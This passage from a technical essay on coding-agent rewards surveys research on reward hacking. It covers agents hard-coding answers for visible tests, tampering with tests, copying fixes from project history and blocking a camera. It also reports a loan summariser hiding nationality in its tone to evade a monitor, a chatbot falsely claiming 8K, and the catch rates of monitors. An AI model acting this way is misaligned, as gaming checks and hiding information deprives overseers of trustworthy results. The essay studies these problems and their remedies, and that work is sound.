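The agent gets the issue and the code, but not the tests. If F and P are the two sets, a patch p earns

R(p) = 1 if p passes every test in F and every test in P, and 0 otherwise.

Training environments are built the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on rewards for coding agents, describes a program that builds tasks from changes to public software projects. The program separates each change into the fix and its tests, restores the code to its earlier state, and accepts the tests only if they fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. This shows that the tests can distinguish one wrong version from one right version, but they may still accept other wrong patches or reject other right ones.

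### One bug and three patches

Suppose that the shop's software has a function that calculates what a customer owes after an exchange, with a negative number for a refund. It should return the new price minus the old price, but it never returns less than zero. The issue reads: "A customer exchanged a £30 kettle for a £25 one and got no refund." Three agents submit patches:

- The first treats every price difference as a refund.
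- The second returns −5 if the prices are exactly £30 and £25, and otherwise runs the old code.
- The third returns the new price minus the old price.

| Test | Correct result | Old code | Always refund | Special case | General repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass: £30 to £25 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Regression: £20 to £30 | +10 | +10 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Held-out: £40 to £28 | −12 | 0 | −12 | 0 | −12 |

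The regression test catches the first patch but not the special case, which leaves almost all of the old behaviour unchanged. Regression tests check that the software still does what it did before, so only the fail-to-pass tests can test whether the bug is really gone.

Suppose that one attempt in a group of eight is the general repair, three are special cases and four fail. With the first two tests as the reward, GRPO gives all four passing attempts an advantage of +1, so three quarters of the positive credit goes to special cases. If the developers add the third test to the reward, the general repair gets +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38. But the third test is then no longer held out, so the developers need new tests to find out what the agent has learned.

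### When the tests run

An agent that runs the first test after each edit learns that its code returned 0 instead of −5. It can use this information to correct the formula or to add the special case.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured both uses with models that are now old. Real issues rarely come with tests, so a model wrote a test from each issue. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of 449 patches passed the model's own test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model then revised the patches that had failed its own test, for up to 15 rounds. After revision, 22 more patches passed the model's test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had already been correct before revision. Revision also broke two correct patches, so the net gain was five solved tasks.

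One of these patches was meant to fix how a web framework displayed stored data. The revised code handled the example in the model's test, but it replaced values it couldn't convert with an empty placeholder, while the hidden test required the original values as text. The agent had stopped working once the visible test passed, though it hadn't cheated to pass it.

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports similar cases: 17–26% of the patches by SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, passed the agent's own test but failed one of the two official sets of tests. For Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure, the figure was 4–5%. Ahmed and colleagues also used patches from Agentless and found a much higher rate, but they calculated it only among patches that had passed the model's test, and they used a different program to write the tests.

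Regression tests remain useful even when the agent knows the fail-to-pass tests. When Ahmed and colleagues revealed the real fail-to-pass tests, 5.8% of the Claude patches that passed them broke a regression test, as did 11.3% of the passing GPT-4o patches.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to distinguish fixing the code from cheating on the tests. They altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task and told the agent to follow the written task, so it could pass only by violating its instructions. Averaged over the models they tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised the pass rate on tasks with altered tests from 33% to 38%.

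If a test runs only once, as the reward, the agent can't use it to correct an honest mistake during the rollout. The agent also can't read the expected value, which makes the test harder to fit. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but success on ordinary tasks also fell. Hiding the tests doesn't fully prevent cheating, though. In the shop's bug, the issue contains the two prices, so an agent could write the special case without seeing the test, and training would then reinforce it.

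Tests that are neither run during the rollout nor used to compute the reward can't teach the agent anything. They only measure how far a good score on the other tests reflects working code. This measurement becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use the same held-out tests to choose between training runs, because they then select runs that happen to pass those tests.

### Visible and held-out tests on long tasks

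In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents build 30 complete programs from written specifications. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test may do both in one query. The measure is

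gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results were much worse. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two was roughly 43–48 percentage points with each of three methods for searching through candidate programs. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The 90th percentile, the gap that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. At that rate, going from the parser to the kernel would add about 50 points, but the data scatter widely around this trend (R² = 0.21). The number of visible tests hardly changed with size, averaging 53 for the short programs and 54 for the long ones,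 although the long ones had nine times as much code. The growing gap may come as much from having fewer tests per line of code as from length.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad if the term suggests a deliberate exploit, because they found few of these when they inspected the programs. The most common failure was *feature isolation*, in which the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts didn't work together. One database with this problem passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Ordinary bugs also produce a gap, even when the agent isn't trying to exploit the tests. If each feature works in 90% of situations and the faults are independent, tests of single features pass 90% of the time, but tests that combine four features pass only about 66%.

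Selecting programs by their scores on visible tests can replace a real solution with a deliberate exploit. In one experiment, an agent writing a compiler first produced a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version only looked up stored answers for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program kept it because its visible score was higher. The experiment didn't change any model's weights, but GRPO using the same score would also reward the lookup table more than the real compiler. More search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and in several settings the gap grew.

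### How often agents write code for particular tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a setting with ample opportunity to cheat. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution file, the tests and the program that runs them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They used the held-out tests, a check for edited test files and several language-model judges to flag suspicious solutions, which a person then reviewed.

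Nine of the problems were *ambiguous* because their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the description. The table gives the results for three commercial coding agents with models from 2025.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problems: answers written for particular tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Clear problems: altered tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
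| Clear problems: method that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Ambiguous problems: answers written for particular tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The 0.7% on the 145 clear problems is a single case. Gabor and colleagues classify the methods that work only for some inputs as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because an agent may offer such a method as its best effort. In a second experiment that included newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they found no significant trend in hacking over time.

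Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but all three agents fitted the tests far more often when the tests were faulty. *ImpossibleBench* reports a similar result for GPT-5, which passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value contradicted the description. Low hacking rates on clean problems are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a training set with many faulty tests.

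### Tests that reject correct patches

Faulty tests are common in the best-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that engineers had already checked for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function by a name that appeared only in the original fix, so other working solutions failed.
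- In 18.8%, the tests checked additional behaviour. One task described a single mathematical fault, but its tests also covered two others that the original developer had fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The auditors chose tasks that were hard for models, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 or so faulty ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark.

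OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were too weak to detect an incomplete fix. Weak coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers' review, and in 4.1% according to the automated pipeline.

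Aggarwal (2026) had two language models look for tests that enforce unstated details, and they flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*). The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When Aggarwal relaxed the tests, 61% of 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because relaxed tests check less.

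An overly strict test only makes an agent look worse when it is used in a benchmark, but when it is used as a reward, it can train the agent to do the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's test requires the repaired function to have a name that the issue doesn't mention. Seven of eight agents write a correct repair under another name and fail. The eighth remembers the name from the project's published code and passes. The training update then reinforces remembering the name and discourages the seven correct repairs.

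OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce from memory the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention, but GPT-5.2 named it in its reasoning, along with the software version that introduced it.

### Shortcuts under reinforcement learning

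The Qwen Team examined what its agents did in training tasks that it had already hardened by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off network access where the task didn't need it. An automated review sorted the rollouts by behaviour. The table shows how common each behaviour was and how often rollouts containing it passed the tests. The overall pass rate was 60.0%.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts (%) | Passed (%) |
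|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

Rollouts that used the shortcuts built into the environment passed less often than average, so *The Verification Horizon* concludes that hardening had reduced the benefit of those shortcuts. The remaining problem was agents that searched for the answer.

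Training can still reinforce a behaviour with a below-average pass rate. Agents may resort to shortcuts mainly on hard tasks. Suppose that on one such task, honest attempts pass 10% of the time and attempts fitted to the visible tests pass 40% of the time. The shortcut's pass rate is well below 60%, but GRPO compares attempts only within the same task, so it would reinforce the shortcut on such tasks.

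In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, the Qwen Team added a *behaviour monitor* that records commands, network access and edited files, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match leads to a penalty on the tokens involved. After each training interval, another agent reviews a sample of rollouts and adds new patterns to the list. The next table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

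| | Without the monitor (%) | With the monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that triggered the monitor | 37.8 | 1.3 |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed without triggering it | 40.2 | 60.5 |

The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the last two rows, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the unmonitored agent, which took more shortcuts. Near the end of the unmonitored run, the share of clean successes fell sharply while the pass rate stayed high.

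The monitor that shaped the training also produced the results, so an agent that learned shortcuts missing from the list would look clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk but don't remove it. The gain in clean successes is still large enough to suggest that the monitored agent learned to solve more tasks itself.

Cursor saw similar workarounds when it trained Composer 2.5. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and Composer has to rebuild it and is rewarded for passing the project's tests. As Composer improved, it found traces of the missing code. In one case it recovered the form of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it reconstructed a software interface from compiled code. Cursor discovered these workarounds with monitoring agents.

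This was an artefact because the task was supposed to train the model to write the feature, and most real requests come without a hidden copy of the answer. A programmer who had lost code by accident might deserve praise for doing the same. Benchmarks have the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

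### Wrong patches that earned a reward

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept a wrong patch. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. A program then ran each passing patch and the original fix on the same inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests for 11 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the original fix. The first version of the audit, published in June 2026, had reported 28.6%, but for three of the 14 tasks it counted as vulnerable, the tests had accepted only the original fix.

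The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks after reading part of the original fix, which an agent in training wouldn't normally see, and on 32.0% without it. A patch that behaves differently may still be a valid alternative. The rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with part of the fix visible when counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes. The success rate depends heavily on the attacker and on the definition of "wrong", so no single percentage describes a set of tests.

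These attacks show what the tests allow, not what agents usually submit. Rajan therefore also examined rollouts that other developers had selected for passing the tests and used to train a coding model. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different answer from the original fix on a case in the issue. A language-model review labelled 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes, with a range of 6.4% to 10.5% across different reviews. No person checked these labels. One patch handled only the exact input in the test, another dropped security checks, and a third loaded 400 of 589 components. In two other training sets, the shares of wrong fixes were 5.4% and 2.3%.

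It is less clear whether such errors do much damage. Rajan makes no claim about training, but mentions a preregistered GRPO experiment on short Python problems where weak tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tests. This result seems to conflict with the Qwen Team's unmonitored run, where shortcuts accounted for about 40% of all passes. The results may differ because scattered errors do less harm than repeated ones, as with step judges, and looking for the original solution is a shortcut that works on many tasks.

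Reward hacking may also do harm outside coding. Rajan cites research which found that models that learn to reward hack in production coding environments become more broadly misaligned, meaning they also act against their developers' intentions in other settings.

### Remedies and their blind spots

Hidden tests stop an agent from copying expected values out of the test file. They don't show how the agent got its code, so a solution recovered from a cache passes them. They can also miss the same errors as the visible tests. In *EvilGenie*, three solutions by Claude Code used a method that wasn't generally correct but passed both the visible and hidden tests, because neither set contained the inputs on which it failed. A few honest solutions in the study each failed one hidden test, for instance because they were too slow or overlooked a rare case.

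Adding visible tests can help if the agent can pass them. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed for several other programs.

Language models can also write tests to block known wrong patches, but many of these tests are faulty. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result failed on the original fix, so they would have rejected correct work. A language-model judge marked repairs as successful on seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's remedy is to accept a new test only if the original fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set.

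Even with this check, a test that accepts the original fix and rejects the wrong patch can still reject a different correct patch. The check also covers only wrong patches that someone has already found. Repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2 took 404 hours of engineering time, yet Rajan found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

Developers can also remove faulty tasks before training. The Qwen Team had an agent inspect each task to decide whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so when every attempt at a task fails, the cause is sometimes bad tests rather than difficulty. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two versions of SWE-bench and similar results on a third. The agent judged clarity more reliably than it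 judged whether the tests matched the description.

Reading the patch can expose what the tests miss. Anyone who reads the shop's code will notice a special case for £30 and £25. On the clear problems in *EvilGenie*, a GPT-5 judge that read the problem and the solution caught every known case of hacking and raised one false alarm, though there were only 12 confirmed cases in all. Larger programs are harder to review. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems and 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. A patch also doesn't show where the agent found its solution, so catching retrieved answers requires a record of the whole rollout.

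Another approach is to let the agent stop and flag a faulty task for a person, as Zhong and colleagues did. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. But under an ordinary test-based reward, an agent that flags the task scores 0, while one that passes the faulty test scores 1. Training would therefore discourage flagging unless developers rewarded it too. They would then have to check the reports, because an agent could otherwise flag every task it finds difficult.

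## Should an action be judged at once or after its consequences are known?

The shop's tests check a repair within minutes, but the special case for £30 and £25 causes harm later, when another customer doesn't get a refund. Developers can have a reviewer score the patch straight away by how sensible it looks, or wait for complaints. Early reviewers can't reward a plan merely because it succeeded in a way nobody understood, but they are easier to fool with an action that only looks good than reviewers who have seen the results. In January 2025, two groups of researchers published training methods, each based on one of these arguments.

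### Supervising the process

The argument for judging early goes back at least to Ought's essay *The spectrum* (2022). Developers who supervise outcomes adjust a system according to how well it performs in practice, while those who supervise the process ask whether each piece of work is the right thing to do, given what they understand about the task. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having seen a series of similar telescopes succeed.

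Ought gives two reasons for preferring to train on process rather than outcomes. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late to train on. And a system optimised for a measured outcome will eventually have an incentive to game the measure. In Ought's example, an adviser for business decisions that is trained on outcomes learns to recommend decisions that look good in hindsight, judged by returns, while one trained on process learns to recommend decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to examine them.

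The essay also concedes that training a whole system for one metric almost always gives a better result on that metric. In both image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced the earlier structured systems.

Scoring each step isn't enough to supervise the process in this sense. If the training program adds later rewards to a step's own score, the agent can still gain from an early step that looks acceptable and makes a later reward easier to get.

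### MONA's objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, therefore stop later rewards from reaching earlier steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Leaving out discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s_i that maximises

r(s_i, a) + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA maximises

r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a),

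where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model. It may ask the agent for its reasons or spend weeks on research, but it must not use what actually happens after the action.

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as replacing one kind of foresight with another. An ordinary agent learns to plan because later rewards reinforce the actions that led to them, whether or not anyone understands why those actions worked. A MONA agent also learns to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that made sense to the overseer beforehand.

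The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. It does not prevent a single action from fooling the overseer, because the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good.

### Three comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the code. Another model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of Gemini's own tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

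Suppose the agent can write either of two correct sets of tests. Its code passes 60% of the first set, which is varied, and all of the second, which is very simple.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total that ordinary training credits to the tests | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Simple | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to write simple tests, while MONA gives it no incentive either way. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agent learned to write simple tests and earned more reward, but its code did worse on held-out tests than the MONA agent's. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the code's score counted towards the reward for the first step. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer,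 which they believe affected learning in subtle ways.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary agent made nearly perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent reached about 70%, the best possible result without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

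The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still encoded it in the tone. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. It was supposed to push in only one, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could collect the reward twice. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01 and an episode lasted at most 50 steps, so the extra steps could never lose more than 0.5, which was less than the reward for the second box. An agent with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

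Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data for a version of this task with a small neural network. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Because these numbers come from the original data files, they confirm the published result but do not independently replicate the training.

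### The limits of the overseer's foresight

One objection to approval is that it limits the agent to what the overseer can foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring the move at once would have marked it down. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising win still achieves the goal, whereas the surprising success in the loan experiment came from using nationality.

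Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They recommend MONA when the outcome measure is flawed and nobody can reliably judge the agent's strategy. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

An overseer can recognise a good action without being able to invent it, so the limit is looser than it may seem. Suppose the approval for an action equals the average reward an expert would go on to earn by taking over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it picks the action with the best continuation at every step, while the expert may sometimes pick a worse one. The proof assumes the approval is exact, which no real overseer can guarantee.

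In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced that policy with two small classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked the reward but did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that can hardly do anything also has little opportunity to hack, as Heath points out, so the result is weak evidence of how safe learned approval is or how much it reduces performance.

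PRO-CUA's gains on web tasks are better evidence that early judgement can train a useful agent. The method meets both of MONA's conditions, because its judge doesn't see the consequences and later scores don't count towards earlier steps. But without a baseline trained on terminal reward, the gains don't show how much performance is lost by judging early.

### Ratings before and after the purchase

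Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* for judging a model's answers after their consequences are known. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. People usually rate an answer right after reading it, so they have to predict whether it will help them, and the answer itself can distort that prediction.

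Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A false claim that one model is suitable makes the customer 95% certain that it is. The paper sets utility at 1 for buying the cheapest suitable item, −1 for buying an unsuitable one, and 0 for buying nothing.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's expectation | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" (false) | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 | −1 |
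| "None of these has 8K" (true) | 0 | 0 |

Ratings favour lies when they are based on expectations and the truth when they are based on results. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, although none did.

The proposed method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the evaluator a likely consequence before asking for a rating:

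1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and chooses one of three products or none. The chatbot can see all the product data, but the customer can't.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, for instance whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. It doesn't base this on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating.
3. The evaluator, also a language model, compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
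4. The training program uses these preferences to update the chatbot.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, an open model, in a simulated marketplace. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of answers, while PPO uses a reward model trained on those pairs. Both columns use a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
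| PPO, feedback with hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, with hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, feedback with hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers rated their satisfaction near the top of the scale but would have been better off buying nothing. The weaker simulator, which was the chatbot's own model, predicted consequences less accurately than the main simulator, a model with 70 billion parameters, but still made the chatbot useful on average. This supports Liang and colleagues' claim that even an inaccurate simulation can help, as long as the chatbot's answer doesn't influence the errors.

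They also tested two versions of the newer Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained with | Immediate rating | Rating after hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The experiment used ten scenarios and prewritten answers. The hindsight was also limited, since buyers learned whether the product was suitable but not whether a cheaper one would have worked as well.

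An evaluator with access to the product data could have spotted the false 8K claim straight away, so timing alone doesn't explain why the immediate ratings failed. Hindsight is harder to replace when no record contains the answer, such as whether a kettle will wake the customer's baby.

### How long to wait

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a judge can miss by stopping early. If later rewards count less by a factor γ per step, and every reward lies between r_min and r_max, then judging after N steps misestimates the difference between two policies by at most

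γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 3.1 after ten days and 0.05 after fifty, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. How long developers need to wait therefore depends heavily on how much they care about late consequences.

Waiting also changes the kind of feedback developers get. According to Jackson and colleagues, users of Cursor's coding agent currently give feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. On longer tasks, users may return only every few hours. Cursor expects their feedback to become "less frequent but also crisper" because they will judge a complete outcome instead of one edit.

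A verdict on the whole task is clearer, but it covers more steps, which makes credit assignment harder. It may also arrive after the model that did the work has been replaced. Cursor's cycle of about five hours keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour, but a user who returns after six hours may be judging the previous model's work. Cursor also uses a slower measure, whether edits stay in the user's code, and reports a 2.28% rise after training on real interactions.

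Late judgement suits forecasting unusually well. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model predicts an event from the information available at the time, and the reward comes after the outcome is known. The reward can therefore be based on evidence that didn't exist when the model made its prediction. A forecaster also usually has no influence over the event, whereas the kettle agent can change much of what a late verifier will examine.

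### Opposite updates for the same step

Suppose the kettle agent has found the right red kettle and can either use the shop's exchange function or cancel the order and place a new one. In a group of four attempts, two use the exchange and two cancel. An overseer who sees only the proposed action scores the exchange 0.8 and the cancellation 0.2, because cancelling seems needlessly complicated. A week later, a verifier looks for complaints linked to the original order and finds them for both exchanges but for neither cancellation.

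| Action | Early score | Early advantage | Late score | Late advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the exchange function (two attempts) | 0.8 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cancel and reorder (two attempts) | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

One judge encourages the step and the other discourages it, and we can't tell from the scores which is right. If the exchange function has a fault and sends kettles without lids, the late judge's score reflects a problem that the overseer didn't know about. But if all four kettles arrived without lids, and cancelling only moved the complaints to a new order number that the verifier doesn't check, the late judge is teaching the agent to hide complaints.

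Someone has to find out why the cancellations scored better. If the exchange function is at fault, the overseer can start approving cancellations for a reason that a person understands. The outcome still influences training, but it no longer rewards the agent automatically. However, investigating takes time, and developers can't do it for every surprising score in thousands of rollouts.

### Seeing an outcome and passing its reward back

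A developer has to decide what the judge may see, and separately whether later rewards count towards earlier steps. The two choices can be combined in four ways:

| | Each step counts only its own score | Later rewards count too |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores before the consequences | MONA, PRO-CUA | Early step scores added up over the rollout |
| Judge scores after the consequences | Hindsight score for a single step | GRPO with terminal reward |

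The choice can also be a matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA in which the agent considers rewards for the next M steps and relies on approval for anything beyond. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made hacking more likely but could compensate for inaccurate approval. Even with very noisy approval, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. But a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In a small example that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it takes a path with a high reward at the second step and a very negative one at the third.

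An agent can still learn unwanted behavior under the setup in the lower left cell of the table, where it learns from one step at a time and the judge knows what happened, which makes the judge harder to fool with a misleading answer. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. They scored each summary by whether a frozen copy of the model, which training didn't change, made the right loan decision from it. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed that signal, even though the training program passed no later reward back to the agent.

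Multi-step reward hacking returned because the summary's own score now included the reward of the next step. Suppose that the approval is the average reward that a frozen policy π_0 collects after the action. Then

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) = Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a and letting π_0 finish. An agent that maximises this will set up any hack that π_0 is likely to complete. If the developers then freeze the improved agent and repeat the procedure, they are carrying out *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm for finding the behaviour with the highest total reward. With enough rounds and ideal conditions, it finds the same hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning.

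Some step scores are estimated by restarting the agent and counting how often it succeeds. These scores carry the same risk because they are based on outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly say that they do not count as approval.

They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | It rejects good plans that it couldn't carry out itself |
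| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | It may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task itself and looks at the result | The agent may nudge it into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
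| Lets the agent finish for real and adds up the rewards | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The order is based on argument, not yet on measurement. Heath built software to test it but hasn't yet run the versions that simulate the rest of the task.

Liang and colleagues' hindsight method also simulates consequences, but its chatbot only advises on one purchase, which leaves little room to set up a later hack. Farquhar and colleagues treat misleading answers as a single-step problem. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would rather give overseers better tools for judging in advance than let them see outcomes. Such tools might work for the 8K claim, which the product data contradicts, but judging in advance is harder when nobody can predict the consequences.

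An overseer can also judge an action after seeing only its immediate result. In the discussion below the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader worried that an agent operating a computer would learn actions that please the overseer but achieve nothing. A reply recommended showing the overseer the state immediately after each action, which seemed safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. For example, if the agent should be booking a table but clicks a restaurant's "Menu" link, an overseer who carelessly approved the click would see the wrong page open. The overseer would still miss problems that appear later, such as a missing kettle lid that nobody notices until the parcel arrives.

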